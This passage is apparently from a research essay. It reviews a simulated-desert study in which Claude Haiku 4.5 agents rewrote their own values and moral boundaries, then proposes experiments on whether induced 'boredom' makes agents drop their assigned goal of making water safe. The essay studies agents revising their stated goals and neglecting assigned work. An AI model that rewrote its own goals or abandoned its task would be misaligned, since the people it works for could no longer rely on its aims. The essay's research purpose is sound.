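In Tallam's experiments, the researcher edited the agents' descriptions. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their own. They put 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where any agent that ran out of water died. Each agent had a fixed description of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit. Each agent also scored its new memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the total reached a threshold, the agent reviewed both descriptions and decided whether to change the copy.

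Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate study with one 40-step run per threshold, 5 of the 25 agents revised their descriptions at a threshold of 40, 2 at 80, and 1 at 150.

If boredom prompted an agent to review its own description, a more sensitive signal would probably give it more chances to rewrite its goals, because the agent would reach a lower threshold sooner. Eight revisions are too few to show whether frequent reviews also change what agents write.

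The statements about self-deception are also hard to interpret. Showing an agent its old and new descriptions side by side may suggest that it should have changed, and the model's training may encourage this kind of moral language. Nobody independently checked how Ng and colleagues classified the boundaries. Many agents died before they could revise anything, and in one set of three runs only 3 of 75 survived. Most importantly, the count of new boundaries measures what agents wrote about themselves, and Ng and colleagues didn't establish that the agents acted on it.

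### Making agents bored on purpose

Neither Tallam nor Ng and colleagues tried to make agents bored. A study that does could build on the design of *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tried to raise or lower the motivation of five language models and recorded which task they chose when offered two.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with the water agent. Half the agents would test wells that always gave the same result, and the other half would test wells whose results followed a pattern they could learn. Both groups would run the same number of tests and read the same amount of text. Each agent could then continue, try another method, move to another task that made the water safer, or start an unrelated project. If boredom can affect an agent's methods and tasks without changing its goal, the repetitive wells should make agents switch methods and tasks more often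 but not stop working to make the water safer.

The researchers would also need to separate the effect of boredom from the effect of having more chances to edit goals. They could let some agents edit their stated goals whenever a boredom signal crossed a threshold, and pair each with an agent that had more varied work and could edit its goals at the same steps. If the bored agents gave up their goals more often than their partners, extra chances to edit couldn't explain the difference.

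Afterwards, the researchers would restore every agent's original goals and test its behavior. Some of the bored agents would keep their own memories, some would get their partners' memories, and some would start with none. If only those with their own memories still neglected the water, the effects of boredom would have persisted in their memories.

The study would also need a baseline for each model. A model that abandons the water for philosophy might not be bored, since some of Szeider's agents philosophised as soon as they had no task.
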